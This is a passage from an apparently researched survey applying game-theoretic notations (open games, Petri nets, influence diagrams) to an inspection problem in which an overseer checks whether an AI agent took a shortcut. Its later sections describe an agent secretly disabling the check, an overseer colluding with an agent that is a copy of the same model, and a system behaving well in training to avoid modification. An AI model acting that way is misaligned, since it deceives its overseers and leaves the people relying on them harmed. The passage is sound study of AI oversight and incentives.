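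Zhu writes that open games are about "information and utility flow between decisions". They have no built-in way to represent resources, synchronisation or reachability (whether a process can ever get into a given state). He regards open games and his own approach as complementary, since an open game could describe the flow of information inside one of his local games.

Open games can represent one game's outcome enabling another, which Zhu says meta-games, in which players choose policies for playing some underlying game, cannot do. External choice lets an earlier move determine which game comes next, and two games side by side can both feed into a third. However, a string diagram has no stock of resources that several games can use up, and the order of its components is fixed in advance. A modeller can encode the overseer's remaining time as part of the state, but must then pass it through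 every component that might use it.

Petri nets also separate incentives from hard limits. Zhu shows that a condition on a step, which he calls a guard, can make an outcome impossible whatever strategies the players choose, while penalties and rewards can change only how attractive the outcome is. In the inspection problem, some undetected shortcuts remain even with a penalty. A rule that no code can run without a certificate from a check would prevent these too, regardless of the agent's payoffs or rationality, provided the certificate is reliable.

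In one of Zhu's examples, a maintenance provider who does bad work can do it again, which destroys cooperation unless the repeat is costly. The same happens here if a caught agent can redo the task without a penalty and still get 1. The shortcut's expected payoff is then 2 − q, which is higher than the payoff from full work unless the overseer always checks.

Zhu's method could also reduce the size of large models. In an earlier study of a company network with 39 segments, a model divided into local games had about 10⁴ tree nodes instead of roughly 10²⁵. But his results on finding equilibria place by place apply when only one game is active at a time, so they would not cover four agents working at once under a single overseer.

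### Open games in AI safety

No one appears to have published an open-games analysis of a specific AI system's incentives. The closest finished work is Eschenbaum et al.'s study of collusion, which used the Open Game Engine to simulate pricing algorithms.

Of the three blog posts the CyberCat Institute lists under "AI safety", *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) is the closest to this subject. It proposes research on AI systems that make decisions in markets and supply chains. The concern is that decisions which look independent may be secretly connected, because many firms buy software from the same supplier or use the same language model. The institute planned to build economic simulations in which a modeller could change each player's algorithm, for example from an optimiser to Q-learning or a language model, without rebuilding the game.

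This is a good use of replaceable components, and the inspection problem would suit it. But the post describes a plan and contains no results. It claims, without measurements, that compositional models are two orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build than conventional ones. It also says they are not inherently more accurate.

The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) proposes a project, unfunded at the time, to build neural networks whose design would guarantee that they act on preferences chosen by the designer, whatever they learn. The institute acknowledges that this guarantee would be only as good as the system's model of the world. The proposal draws on the mathematics behind open games but does not analyse a game.

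No direct translation between open games and influence diagrams seems to exist either, but an indirect one does. Hammond and colleagues convert MAIDs into game trees and back, and Capucci and colleagues convert game trees into open games with agency. An analyst could apply both conversions to the inspection problem and keep the same Nash equilibria. But going through trees loses the advantages of both notations. The compact MAID of ten separate pairs would become a tree with more than a million endpoints. The route also works only for complete games, so it cannot translate a component such as H that still lacks an agent. A direct translation would be useful because it could bring the incentive tests to string diagrams and typed, replaceable components to MAIDs.

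### Assumptions about AI agents

All three versions of the inspection problem assume a fixed set of players, known payoffs and a stated rule for how each player chooses. Each of these assumptions is harder to justify for AI systems.

The agent and the overseer might be copies of the same model. If the overseer adopts the agent's payoffs, the agent will take the shortcut and the overseer won't check it, so the agent will gain 2 and the people relying on the overseer will lose 2. Both MAIDs and open games with agency can assign two decisions to one player, but the analyst has to know that the same player makes both. *Discovering Agents* (2023), a paper listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, offers a causal definition for finding out whether a system contains an agent.

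*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the problem of actions that nobody anticipated. Suppose the agent can secretly disable the check and always get 2. It will then never do the full work, which nobody could have predicted from the original table. The MAID would also be wrong. It lacks an arrow from the agent's action to the check, so the test for instrumental control would wrongly rule out an incentive. In the open game, the set X would be incomplete. The agenda mentions a known result about the best contract for an employer who does not know what a worker can do, but that result assumes that no action could severely harm the employer. We cannot assume this about a capable AI system.

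Payoffs may also change during the game. AISI notes that developers can modify an AI system's utility function in response to its behaviour, and that a system that knows this may act to avoid modification. An agent might then do full work during training for reasons not included in our table.

The choice of equilibrium concept also matters. If the overseer publicly commits to checking at random with probability just above 1/3, the agent always does full work. The overseer's payoff is then almost 5/3 instead of 2/3, without any log. AISI suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow when AI systems can make credible commitments, for instance by showing each other their code.

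Finally, training may not produce equilibrium play. Agarwal and colleagues say that a system has an incentive towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour locally more likely. In their model, learning generally does not settle on the mixed equilibrium, so finding that equilibrium, in any of the three notations, would not have predicted the result of training. They therefore keep adjusting the rewards of both the solver and the auditor to hold them near full work without checks, a state that is not an equilibrium for any fixed rewards of the kind in our table. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this method reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 per cent compared with their best baselines. On a separate coding benchmark, it reduced them by 32 per cent compared with fixed rewards.
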